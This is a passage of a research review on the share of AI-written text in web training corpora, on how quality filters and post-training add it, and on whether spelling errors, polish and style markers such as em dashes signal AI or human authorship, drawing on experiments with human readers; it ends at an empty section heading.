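Most large training corpora include text from Common Crawl. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts its size at over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month, and explains that developers generally use a filtered version because the raw archive is full of duplicates, leftover code and unwanted material. The snapshots a developer uses and the pages they keep both affect how much of the training text is AI-written.

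The AI-written share of a training set depends heavily on which snapshots the developer uses. Pooling all 71 of the snapshots that Visokay and colleagues studied in equal parts would give a share of roughly 6 or 7 percent, because about half of them date from before ChatGPT. Using only the latest snapshot would give 24 percent. Removing duplicates across snapshots would raise the pooled figure, since an old page that appears in dozens of snapshots would count only once.

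Filters are good at removing machine-made nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) followed pages from Nepenthes, a tool that website owners use to trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of gibberish. The tool strings words together based on which words tend to follow which, so the phrases sound like English. FineWeb, a widely used public corpus made from Common Crawl, keeps about 3 percent of the archived maze pages. A search of more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two snapshots found only one maze page, which FineWeb's language filter had rated as English with 98.5 percent confidence.

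Fluent machine text gets through much more easily. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) reports a machine-generated content farm of 1.4 million documents in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a version of FineWeb for languages other than English. The farm made up 5.3 percent of the documents but 12.3 percent of the words, because its pages were long. The share of words is more relevant because models train on words, and a count of web pages could understate the AI share in the same way.

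Šuppa and colleagues then applied stricter versions of the usual checks, requiring that a document be unmistakably Slovak and have almost no duplicates. The farm's documents passed 86.6 percent of the time and the rest of the corpus only 52.0 percent, so tightening the filters here would have raised the share of machine text.

This is one content farm in one language, though, and it may be weak evidence about chatbots. Šuppa and colleagues identified it by its web addresses, not with a detector. A native speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled documents to be junk or not proper Slovak, so some of its pages may be fine. The farm was largest in a snapshot from early 2023, when it made up 38.7 percent of the Slovak documents. ChatGPT had been released only about two months earlier, so an older kind of text generator may have produced much of the farm's text.

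### Do quality filters favor AI text?

Besides running simple checks, many developers train a small program, called a quality classifier, to score each page. They train it on examples of good and bad text so that it gives higher scores to pages resembling the good ones. The choice of good examples therefore determines what kind of prose the new model is trained on.

Some quality filters use edited human writing as their examples of good text. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes the filter for Google's PaLM model, a filter that used Wikipedia, books and a collection called OpenWebText as good examples and unfiltered Common Crawl pages as bad ones. Books and Wikipedia articles have usually been corrected several times, so such a filter presumably favors polished text and would let through AI text that is equally polished.

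A filter that favors flawless pages can raise the AI share of a dataset without changing the chance that a flawless page is AI-written. In the previous section's invented example, 90 percent of AI pages and 30 percent of human pages are flawless. If 24 percent of pages are AI-written, a filter that keeps 80 percent of flawless pages and 20 percent of pages with mistakes will keep 74 percent of the AI pages and 38 percent of the human ones. The AI share then rises to 38 percent. But 63 percent of the remaining human pages are now flawless, so the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5. These two changes cancel exactly in the odds formula, and a flawless page has a 49 percent chance of being AI-written both before and after filtering.

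A filter that selects only for polish keeps equally clean pages at the same rate, whoever wrote them. It therefore raises the overall share of AI text in the training data without making a clean page any more likely to be AI-written. That likelihood would rise only if the filter kept AI pages at a higher rate than equally clean human pages.

Some filters could favor AI text because their good examples include it. *Gaperon* (2025) discusses the classifier used to filter training data for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The classifier's good examples combined AI-generated instructions with highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A page that reads like a chatbot's explanation would probably score well. Other filters learn from AI ratings. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes using the model Qwen2.5-72B to rate 100,000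 web pages for educational value, to produce training examples for a filter for an Arabic corpus.

Neither source tests whether the resulting filter prefers AI text to human text of similar quality. The nearest evidence comes from *Gaperon*, which hid questions from standard AI tests in a large collection of web pages and had four classifiers score everything. The classifiers that produced the best training data also tended to rank the hidden questions highest, so classifiers can favor a kind of text that nobody meant to select. A simple experiment could check for the same effect with AI text by pairing human articles with AI-written ones on the same topics, matched for length and number of errors, and comparing their scores.

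### Tell-tale phrases in training corpora

Researchers can also search a published corpus for phrases that chatbots use. Bestvater and colleagues found that AI-favored words and dashes have become more common on the web. People use these too, but they rarely write "as an AI language model" except when quoting a chatbot, so that phrase is a much clearer sign of AI writing.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted this phrase in two corpora. It never appears in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile (2020), but appears about 730 times in the 2.6 trillion tokens of Dolma v1.7 (2024), or 0.28 times per billion. Phrases that mention chatbots from the outside, such as "the chatbot said", appear 1,415 times in Dolma and 138 times in the Pile. Much of that difference is due to size, since Dolma is almost seven times as large.

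These counts show that text from chatbots had begun to enter training corpora by 2024, but they are a poor measure of how much. Chatbots use the phrase mainly when they talk about themselves or refuse a request, and anyone who publishes AI text has a reason to delete it, so a corpus could be one-third AI-written and rarely contain the phrase. Dolma was also released before most of the growth that Visokay and colleagues measured.

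### AI text that developers add on purpose

Šekrst found far more chatbot language in the data for post-training. The example conversations used for OLMo 2 contain "as an AI language model" about 2,664 times per billion tokens, nearly 10,000 times the rate in Dolma. This collection is about 1/4,000 the size of Dolma but contains the phrase more than twice as many times. A second collection, used to teach the model which of two answers is better, contains it 4,907 times per billion tokens.

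Developers chose these post-training examples, whereas nobody selected Dolma's text sentence by sentence. Post-training therefore adds a concentrated set of AI-style answers that the base model was not trained on, regardless of how much of the web is AI-written. This is a reason to expect the two kinds of model to treat polished text differently, even when they share a pretraining corpus.

Developers also deliberately add AI text to the main training corpus. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), from Microsoft, describes a small coding model trained partly on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) proposes having a model reword web pages, for example in the style of Wikipedia, and training on both the new versions and the originals. A reworded page keeps the content of its source, but its prose has been polished by AI, so it resembles the AI-edited text that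 people publish.

If reworded pages look like ordinary web pages, the model mostly learns that clean prose is common, but if they come with a label or a recognizable AI style, it can learn to associate clean prose with an AI author. Developers know exactly how much of this text they add, so they could report its share without using a detector. Outsiders can check only models with published training data, which is why Šekrst could trace OLMo 2 but not the leading commercial models.

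## Comparisons of human and AI text: are errors a human trait?

In casual writing, people make several times as many spelling mistakes as AI systems do. But enough people make few mistakes that a text with few mistakes is only weak evidence of an AI author. In edited writing, the difference nearly disappears. Word choice separates human from AI text much better than correctness does.

### Mistakes in casual writing

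In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) asked online participants and OpenAI's GPT-4 models to write advice to a friend with relationship problems. A spell checker run on 1,085 human texts and 1,421 AI texts flagged an average of 0.77 mistakes per 100 words in the human texts (standard deviation 1.25) and 0.12 in the AI texts (standard deviation 0.26).

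People made about six times as many mistakes as AI did, but the error rate separated individual texts only moderately well. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen human text has a higher error rate than a randomly chosen AI text, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the error rate can't tell the two apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues found values between 0.69 and 0.73. The AUC is this low despite the large gap in averages because many human texts have few or no mistakes, while a minority with many mistakes pull the human average up.

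Vocabulary distinguished human from AI text far better than spelling did, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.96. The AI used rarer words. When English words were ranked from most to least common, the average rank was 707 in the human texts and 1,116 in the AI texts. A model trained to predict text like this would learn more about the author from word choice than from spelling.

The researchers also told half of the writers to sound as human as possible. Given this instruction, GPT-4 opened with "hey", added slang such as "lol" and chose more common words, but it did not add typos. Its error rate was 0.09 per 100 words with the instruction and 0.15 without it.

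AI text tends to have too few mistakes even when researchers try to put them in. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) describes AI essays made to imitate the errors of English learners. These essays generally had fewer errors per 100 words than real learners' essays, although the gap tended to narrow at higher proficiency levels. In one sample of 30, seven had no labeled errors.

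Newer models also write cleanly in languages that older ones handled badly. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveys 44 studies, more than half of which used GPT-3.5. One found fewer grammatical errors in English AI text than in human text. Another found that AI-written clinical text in Japanese often had grammatical mistakes and sometimes used the wrong writing system. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a more recent test of Japanese answers about stroke care, reports no typographical errors from Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among models tested in October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro made typographical errors in three answers and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in eleven. The test did not include human answers for comparison.

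A few errors even point to an AI author, such as the leftover codes from a chatbot's citation tool that Wikipedia editors mention in *Contextuality and Contradictions*.

### Mistakes in edited writing

The gap is smaller when the human texts come from more formal genres. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, ran a grammar checker on three collections of human and AI text and reported the average number of flags per document. Dividing by average document length gives a rate for each collection:

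- **Ghostbuster** (student essays, creative writing and news): 1.0 flags per 100 words in human text and 0.9 in AI text.
- **COLING** (mostly informational text, from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers): 2.1 in human text and 1.9 in AI text.
- **PAN CLEF** (essays, news and fiction): 2.0 in human text and 1.1 in AI text.

The larger gap in the PAN CLEF collection may reflect its choice of human texts more than carelessness. These include passages by people told to disguise their style and old novels from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. A grammar checker can flag old spellings and dialect in dialogue even when the author made no mistake.

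Grammar checkers also flag matters of style, which probably explains why the AI texts have so many flags. If half the flags in the Ghostbuster collection are false alarms that affect both kinds of text equally, the real error rates are about 0.5 and 0.4 per 100 words, which is still a small difference. Most of the AI texts came from models released in 2024 or earlier, so current models might score lower.

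Published research contains very few of the most familiar mistakes. *Casual inference and pubic health* (Barnett, 2024), whose title misspells "causal" and "public" on purpose, reports a search of more than 32 million medical abstracts. Barnett and Nicole White searched for 15 common errors, such as "odds ration" for "odds ratio". The rate rose from 0.1 per 10,000 abstracts in 1970 to 8.7 in 2023, which Barnett attributes partly to pressure to publish quickly.

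Fifteen errors are only a small part of the possible mistakes. But even if the full error rate were 100 times higher, about nine in ten human abstracts would be clean. If AI abstracts never had mistakes, they would then be only about 1.1 times as likely to be clean as human ones.

Comparing human and AI versions of the same edited articles would be more informative. In a study quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2026), *The Economist* asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to write versions of its articles from short summaries. The magazine was looking for the hallmarks of AI style, but counting mistakes in both sets of articles would directly measure the likelihood ratio for professional journalism.

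### What an error-free text is worth

The figures from Kleinberg and colleagues give a rough likelihood ratio for a 500-word text with no spelling mistakes. The ratio is only illustrative, because it applies error rates from short pieces of advice to the whole web.

Suppose that every human makes 0.77 mistakes per 100 words and every AI makes 0.12, at random. A 500-word text then contains 3.85 mistakes on average if a human wrote it and 0.6 if an AI did. The chance that it contains none is

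human: e^(−3.85) = 0.021

AI: e^(−0.6) = 0.549

The likelihood ratio is about 26, which raises the chance of an AI author from Visokay and colleagues' prior share of 24 percent to 89 percent.

But this assumes that everyone spells equally well. If they did, chance alone would give 100-word texts a standard deviation of about 0.88 mistakes, and the observed figure was 1.25. A gamma distribution, a curve often used for rates that vary between people, can represent the extra spread. It lets most people have low error rates and a few have high ones. Its shape k and scale θ follow from the average and from the variance that remains after subtracting the part due to chance:

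kθ = 0.77

kθ² = 1.25² − 0.77 = 0.79

This gives a k of about 0.75 and a θ of about 1.03. The chance that a 500-word human text has no mistakes is then

(1 + 5θ)^(−k) = 0.26

About one human text in four is now error-free, up from one in fifty. The AI texts vary no more than expected by chance, so their error-free share stays at 55 percent. The likelihood ratio falls to about 2, and the probability that an error-free text has an AI author falls to 40 percent.

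The texts were longer than 100 words, averaging 195 in a collection of about 489,000. Chance explains less of the variation in longer texts, so more of it must come from real differences in error rates. Using 195 words instead of 100 lowers the ratio a little further.

| Assumption about human writers | Clean human texts | Clean AI texts | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
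| All make mistakes at the average rate | 2% | 55% | 26 | 89% |
| Rates differ; 100-word texts | 26% | 55% | 2.1 | 40% |
| Rates differ; 195-word texts | 34% | 55% | 1.6 | 34% |

Letting the error rate vary from person to person is much more realistic. Some people spell well, some use autocorrect and some reread what they write, and the measured spread is too wide for a single rate. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) also reports that human authors differ more from one another than a human and a language model do. That study covers sentence structure and older models, so it supports the general idea that human authors vary, but not these particular numbers.

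Better spelling by newer models would not change the result much. If an AI never made a mistake and 26 percent of human texts were error-free, error-free texts would be just under 4 times as common among AI texts as among human ones (1/0.26). The chance that an error-free text had an AI author would then be about 55 percent.

Several mistakes in a text are much stronger evidence of a human author than no mistakes are of an AI author. In the 100-word version of the model, 46 percent of human texts have three or more flagged mistakes, compared with only 2 percent of AI texts. Three or more mistakes are therefore about 20 times as likely in a human text, so finding them lowers the chance of an AI author from 24 percent to less than 2 percent.

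Genre matters as much as variation between people. With the Ghostbuster rates, the ratio for a 500-word text with no flags is only about 1.4, even if every human makes mistakes at the same rate.

### AI style markers are a separate signal

Style markers, such as words and sentence patterns that AI models use often, can make correct prose look like AI output. Bestvater and colleagues counted how often four of these markers appeared per 10,000 words on English web pages published after ChatGPT's release.

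| Marker | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas (before "and" in a list) | 34.0 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
| AI vocabulary, such as "delve" and "pivotal" | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| Negative parallelism ("it's not just X, it's Y") | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

These markers are all correct but optional. Many editors require Oxford commas, and em dashes are common in journalism and academic writing. A model that relies on these markers could therefore misclassify some professional human prose as AI text, even if it does not use spelling as a signal.

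The counts combine human and AI pages, so they understate how much more common each marker is in AI text. If AI wrote a third of the words in early 2026 and people still used em dashes at the early 2023 rate, the AI text would contain about 22 em dashes per 10,000 words, nearly four times the human rate. The real figure could be higher or lower, since people may have started using more em dashes, or fewer to avoid suspicion.

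The markers also spread at different times. AI vocabulary had doubled by early 2024 and then leveled off, while em dashes became more common mainly after 2024. In the older studies that Terčon and Dobrovoljc reviewed, AI text contained fewer dashes than human text, so a dash was then weak evidence of a human author. It became evidence of an AI author only as models changed. A predictor therefore has to account for roughly when a page was written to interpret a dash correctly.

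Em dashes have also become more common in places where many human professionals write. Brewster (2026), in *AI-Generated Substacks?*, analyzed 1,276 essays from 143 Substack newsletters. The average essay had about one em dash per 1,000 words before ChatGPT and nearly five in early 2026. The 2026 rate is more than four times that of Bestvater and colleagues' web pages in the same period, so an em dash in a newsletter is weaker evidence of AI authorship than one on an ordinary web page. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, reports that em dashes also became more common in medical preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

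Prose without errors can still contain strong markers of AI writing, as research papers show. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted the phrase "rather than" in papers on natural language processing, the study of language with computers. Its frequency rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 4,744 papers from 2019 to 0.99 in 1,821 papers from 2026. They also had three GPT models write full papers from the titles and abstracts of 400 real ones, and the phrase was even more common in those. They cite an industry study in which GPT-6 Astra used this and similar contrasts about 12 times as often as human writers.

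Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the habit. Developers often train an assistant on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and both the raters and the scoring models tended to favor answers with "rather than". The phrase may improve a single answer but become tiresome over a whole paper, and comparing two answers cannot reveal that. If this is right, developers could remove the marker by changing how they train assistants, without affecting how correctly the assistants write.

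### When AI lightly edits human text

AI editing removes human mistakes and can also add AI wording. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, measured how little editing it takes to change a detector's classification. They took 300 human texts written before language models were common and had five models polish them to different degrees. They discarded versions that strayed too far from the original meaning and ran the remaining texts, about 14,700, through 12 detectors.

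The detector GLTR flagged 6.8 percent of the original texts and 41 percent of those with only "extremely minor" changes by GPT-4o. GLTR measures how often a text uses words that a language model would predict. Typos are usually hard to predict, so correcting them makes a text look more AI-like by this measure, even if a human copy editor makes the corrections.

The edits do more than correct errors, though. In one example, GPT-4o added missing commas and capitalized "wednesday", but it also put asterisks around film titles, a formatting habit of chatbots. Saha and Feizi did not include versions corrected by a human editor, so their results cannot separate the effect of better spelling and punctuation from the effect of AI habits.

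The commercial detectors also flagged many texts after "extremely minor" edits by Llama 2, a small model from 2023. ZeroGPT flagged 32 percent, Pangram 43 percent and GPTZero 65 percent. These edits may have been heavier than the label suggests, because Llama 2 probably rewrote more than the instructions allowed. Of the 1,200 versions that each model produced at the four named levels of editing, 744 of Llama 2's were close enough to the original meaning to keep, compared with 1,152 of GPT-4o's.

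More editing did not always lead to more flags. One detector flagged 48 percent of texts with minor edits and 52 percent of those with major ones. Flag rates were lowest for paper abstracts and highest for speeches. Abstracts are usually clean already, so the AI may have had less to change.

AI editors also change more than they are asked to. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut the share of pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and raised the share of adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. The students' revisions usually changed the share of any type of word by less than 5 percent.

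Even edits meant only to fix grammar could change the argument. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their advantages did not outweigh their disadvantages. Claude Haiku's version kept the conclusion but reversed the reason to the disadvantages not outweighing the advantages. The expert comments may have encouraged larger changes than a plain request to fix grammar would, but the students received the same comments and changed much less.

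These findings seem to conflict with those of Shan and colleagues, who measured AI-edited text as close to its human source, but the two teams used different instructions and measured different things. An AI editor can remove the first person and shift the argument while barely changing the variety of the vocabulary. A predictive model that treats an AI-polished text as partly the work of an AI may be responding correctly to the new wording, whether or not the missing typos also affect its prediction.

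AI's effect on writing also depends on how people use it. In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them had access to a chatbot. Participants who used it mainly for information or advice wrote essays similar in content to those of people without access. Only heavy users' essays formed a distinct cluster.

### Does sophisticated prose still suggest a skilled author?

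Before chatbots, writing well took effort, so good prose suggested that the author had also taken care over the content. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this still holds, using 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. The researchers looked for signs of AI in the abstracts, scored the complexity of the writing from sentence and word length, and used later publication in a journal or conference as a rough measure of quality.

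Among papers from 2023 onward, more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication when the paper showed no signs of AI, but a lower chance when it did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

Weaker researchers may have used AI more, so the study does not show that AI made the research worse. It also measured complexity rather than polish, and a sentence can be long and full of errors or short and perfect. Still, for a model trained on such papers, sophisticated prose is weaker evidence of good research, unless something else in the context suggests that a human wrote it.

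Sophisticated English is also a weaker sign of an author's background than it was. In *Bridging Language Barriers*, Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025) studied about 1.25 million abstracts and used GPT-4o to guess from authors' names whether they were native English speakers. Before ChatGPT, papers by non-native speakers had the least varied vocabulary. By November 2024 they had the most varied, although the groups were then very close. The complexity of non-native speakers' writing had also risen almost one US school grade above the earlier trend, compared with about half a grade for native speakers.

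Names are an imperfect guide to native language, and the differences between the groups were always small compared with those between individual papers. Vocabulary was therefore never a reliable way to identify one author's background, and it is now much less reliable.

Authors rarely say when AI has helped them. *The Behavioral Signature of GenAI in Scientific Communication* (Askitas, 2025) estimates that at least 16 percent of economics abstracts in one series of working papers after March 2023 show signs of AI use. Only 5.3 percent of the papers mentioned generative AI, even counting papers on the subject, and a search for statements that AI had helped with the writing found none. A model trained on these papers would be trained on AI-assisted prose published under human names without disclosure.

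This could make a model more likely to continue polished academic prose as human writing, since such prose usually appears under a human name. But the prose it predicts under that name may increasingly read as if an AI had edited it. Someone who wants writing like a skilled human's would probably get better results by showing expertise in the prompt's content than by making its prose more elaborate.

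## Experiments and surveys on how people read polish

Readers disagree about whether mistakes suggest an AI or a human author, and most rely more on vocabulary and tone. The few readers who are very good at spotting AI text do associate it with correct grammar. By 2026, some writers were leaving typos in their work to look human.

These opinions could affect a predictive model in two ways. First, people publish them. If someone replies to a tidy forum post by asking whether ChatGPT wrote it, the post and reply can enter a training corpus as one document, and a model trained on it learns to predict such replies after tidy prose, even if the commenter was wrong. It is less clear whether such pages would also make a model *continue* tidy prose as an AI would, because they show readers' opinions about the author rather than how the author writes. Second, writers read the same opinions and adjust.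 If careful people start adding mistakes, fewer human texts will be clean, and polish will become stronger evidence of an AI author.

### Experiments on mistakes as a cue

The best-known early experiments used models from before ChatGPT. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) showed 4,600 people self-descriptions typical of job, dating and home-rental sites, some from real profiles and some from language models. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped much.

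A separate group of 1,300 people marked which descriptions had grammatical problems. They reported problems in 19.6 percent of their ratings of human text and 14.8 percent of their ratings of AI text, so bad grammar was weak evidence of a human author. Descriptions with grammatical problems were 15 percent less likely to be AI-written, but participants in the main experiments were 5 percent more likely to call them AI-written. When they explained their choices, some participants attributed errors to a poor AI and others to a fallible human.

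This misreading barely lowered their accuracy. If half the texts were human and half AI, someone who labeled every description with a reported problem human and the rest AI would have been right only about 52 percent of the time.

Spelling mistakes were a much better cue in the relationship advice that Kleinberg and colleagues collected, where the human texts had about six times as many as GPT-4's, but readers hardly used them. About three readers rated each text on a scale from definitely AI to definitely human, and the correlation between their ratings and the rate of mistakes was only 0.19. For texts written under instructions to sound human, it was 0.07. Even these figures may overstate how much the readers noticed, because each covers human and AI texts together. The human texts had more mistakes and also sounded more human in other ways, so some correlation would appear even if no reader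 noticed a mistake.

These readers were good at the task, though. When neither author had been trying to sound human, the readers' ratings separated human from AI texts with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.88. Vocabulary probably helped them more than spelling did. Texts with rarer words tended to seem less human to them (a correlation of −0.56).

The clearest evidence that some people read polish as a sign of AI comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers compared five "experts", who often used language models for writing, with four nonexperts, who used them for other things or not at all. Both groups read 30 articles from American publications and 30 that GPT-4o had written for the same titles. The experts caught 93 percent of the AI articles on average and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the human ones. The nonexperts caught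 57 percent and wrongly flagged 52 percent, and were nearly as confident. Nonexperts thought humans were more likely to write grammatically, while experts thought AI was.

The experts then judged 240 more articles, and about a quarter of their explanations mentioned grammar or punctuation. But that category includes remarks about a writer's varied use of dashes and brackets, so fewer than a quarter were about correctness. Vocabulary came up in 53 percent of explanations and sentence structure in 36 percent. Professional editors had already corrected the human articles, which must have left few mistakes to find.

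Relying on grammar may even have made experts worse at detecting AI text. Russell and colleagues describe two of the five experts as stressing either grammar or AI's habit of listing things in threes. Those two had the lowest detection rates over all 300 articles, 88 and 59 percent, while the other three caught at least 93 percent. The expert who scored 59 percent took slang and contractions as signs of a human, and missed every article that OpenAI's o1-pro had written with instructions to avoid sounding like AI. Five people are too few to settle which cues work best, but this expert's misses show how easily a model can fake an informal style.

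Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested more directly whether beliefs about grammar matter. They gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one the real continuation of a text and the other a continuation by GPT-4o. Participants who were told the right answer after each pair were correct 65 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who were not.

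Before starting, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that AI produces grammatically correct text. In the group without feedback, each extra point of agreement multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.26, so the odds were about four times as high at the top of the scale as at the bottom. In the group with feedback, agreement made no difference, perhaps because those participants could correct a wrong belief as they went along. The researchers are cautious about this result because their other questions about attitudes to AI showed no consistent pattern.

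The same participants found the AI passage easier to read in about 70 percent of pairs, but they tended to choose the more readable passage as the human one. Readers who know that AI writes correctly can therefore still mistake its smooth prose for a person's.

### Reviews, labels and surveys

Outside experiments, people usually bring up AI authorship as a criticism. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model flagged 38 as apparent accusations of AI authorship, and 36 of them were. In four of the 36, the main evidence was poor writing or editing, the opposite of what Russell and colleagues' experts looked for. One reviewer offered AI, bad editing and a non-native author as alternative explanations for the same faults.

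Only four reviews cited bad editing as a sign of AI. Eight others mainly cited a recognizable style, seven cited shallow content and seven gave no evidence. The choice of low-star reviews also favors this kind of finding, because people writing one-star reviews are looking for faults and are unlikely to mention a lack of typos. The reviews show that some readers blame AI for bad editing, but not how many others associate it with good editing.

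At least two of the accusations were wrong, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Readers were also more likely to blame a book's faults on AI if the book was about AI. Among reviews that strongly criticized a book as shallow, the reviewer also suspected AI in 13.0 percent of those for books about AI, compared with 4.4 percent for books on history, gardening and self-help. A model trained on such reviews would learn when people make the accusation, whether or not it is true.

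Wikipedia editors rarely mention grammar, correct or incorrect, when they explain why they suspect text is AI-written. *Contextuality and Contradictions* covers 11,882 tags that editors placed on suspected AI text between October 2024 and September 2026, 6,046 of them with a reason. The researchers labeled each reason by the evidence it gave. Neither correct grammar nor grammatical errors were among the 25 most common labels, the last of which applied to only 1.4 percent of reasons. Editors cited vocabulary typical of language models in 24 percent of reasons and a promotional tone in 13 percent.

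This is weaker evidence than the number of tags suggests. Three editors placed about 70 percent of the tags that the researchers could trace to an editor. Editors cited Wikipedia's guide to AI writing in 40 percent of the reasons they gave. The guide advises against treating perfect grammar as a sign of AI writing, so editors who follow it would have little reason to mention grammar.

The reasons editors give for their tags have also become less informative. About 80 percent named some feature of the text in December 2025, but fewer than 20 percent did by September 2026. Many editors now just link to a noticeboard where others have already reported the page. A model trained on the newer tags could learn which pages editors suspect, but would have to infer the features itself.

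The same researchers collected 74 surveys from high school and college students in Vermont, who disagreed about whether mistakes are a sign of AI writing. Some said they recognized AI by its lack of spelling and grammar errors, and others by its strange grammar and simple mistakes. One student described AI writing as having both extremely formal grammar and many grammatical errors. Another objected to grammar that was more careful than a text message needs.

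### Why the findings conflict

| Study | Readers | Texts | How they treated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Online participants | Profiles by people and models from before ChatGPT | Slightly as a sign of AI |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Online participants | Relationship advice by people and GPT-4 | Almost no effect |
| Russell and colleagues | Four nonexperts | Edited articles and GPT-4o versions | As a sign of AI |
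| Russell and colleagues | Five frequent users of AI for writing | Edited articles and versions by three models | As a sign of a human |
| Dibia | Critical Amazon reviewers | Bestselling books of unknown authorship | As a sign of AI, in 4 of 36 accusations |
| *Contextuality and Contradictions* | Wikipedia editors | Encyclopedia articles | Rarely mentioned them |
| *Contextuality and Contradictions* | Students in Vermont | AI writing in general | Both ways |

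Model quality explains some of this. The models that Jakesch and colleagues used produced more nonsense and repetition than people did, so readers who associated AI with nonsense could reasonably have expected bad grammar too. Dibia suggests that older or cheaper models may have written some of the books that reviewers complained about. But weak models can't be the whole explanation, because Russell and colleagues' nonexperts still expected bad grammar from AI when they read GPT-4o's articles.

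The experts and nonexperts read the same articles, so experience is a better explanation for the difference between them. The kind of experience seems to matter. In WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, Liam Dugan, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, says that most people are bad at detecting AI text and that the exceptions use AI often and have a lot of practice at detecting it. Milička and colleagues, however, found no link between how often people used AI and how well they did. Both can be true if people improve by working closely with AI prose and knowing where it came from. Asking a chatbot for recipes every day provides little of that practice. Participants who see the right answer after every pair get some of it in half an hour.

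Readers notice writing that doesn't fit its genre, such as perfect punctuation in a text message or typos in a book they paid for. *Contextuality and Contradictions* argues that this kind of mismatch often prompts people to suspect AI. The students in that study thought AI sounded too neutral for a conversation, while the Wikipedia editors thought it sounded too enthusiastic for an encyclopedia.

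The reviewers who blamed AI for bad editing may have been partly right about the books they review. Self-published books drew more suspicion than books from established publishers, and a self-published author may have no copy editor. If AI-written books are more often self-published, mistakes and AI authorship will tend to occur together, even if AI makes fewer mistakes than a human would in a first draft. A predictor that learned this association from book samples would be wrong to apply it to forum posts.

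### Typos as a sign of a human author

Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, found in earlier research on online dating that readers took typos as a sign that the writer was uneducated or didn't care. In *Does a typo prove you're human?* (Hindi, 2026), she says that a typo may now suggest the opposite, because it shows that the writer took the time to write the message personally.

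Several journalists describe writers who make their prose less polished so that readers won't take it for AI. Hollandbeck (2026) reports in *Contrariwise* that people now insert typos on purpose to prove that they wrote something themselves. Vermes, in *People Are Loading Their Writing With Typos to Prove They're Not AI*, repeats an argument from *The Atlantic* that small, forgivable typos now mark a text as human and therefore worth reading. Other writers change their tone. Sarah Suzuki Harvard, a Brooklyn copywriter, says in To Vima's *Writers Are Going to Extremes to Prove They Didn't Use AI* that she adds exclamation points and phrases like "hey yo, for real" to posts and essays, though she dislikes doing it.

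According to Pal (2026), in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes*, AI detectors are leading writers to rethink their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation. *为了去AI味，人类开始主动写烂文章了……* (程, 2026), a humorous article about people writing badly to lose the "AI flavor", describes Chinese readers who accept wrong characters, missing subjects and swearing as proof of a human author and accuse elegant writers of using AI.

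None of these reports measures how many writers do this, and the examples may be unusual. In Kleinberg and colleagues' experiments, people told to sound human made 0.72 spelling mistakes per 100 words, slightly fewer than the 0.81 made by people without that instruction, and readers didn't find their texts any more human. But those writers had no reputation to protect, and someone whose clients have accused them of using AI might behave differently. Researchers could check by tracking the same writers' spelling from 2021 to 2026, if they could separate deliberate typos from the effects of better autocorrect.

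*Contextuality and Contradictions* describes Humanizer, a popular add-on for AI agents that turns Wikipedia's guide into a list of patterns to remove. Because the guide doesn't treat correct grammar as a sign of AI, Humanizer would presumably remove AI style markers and leave the spelling perfect. 程 reports that GPT-6 Astra already uses long dashes only an eighth as often as people do. If AI text loses these markers but keeps its clean spelling, polish will make up more of the remaining evidence.

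### What deliberate typos would do to the likelihood ratio

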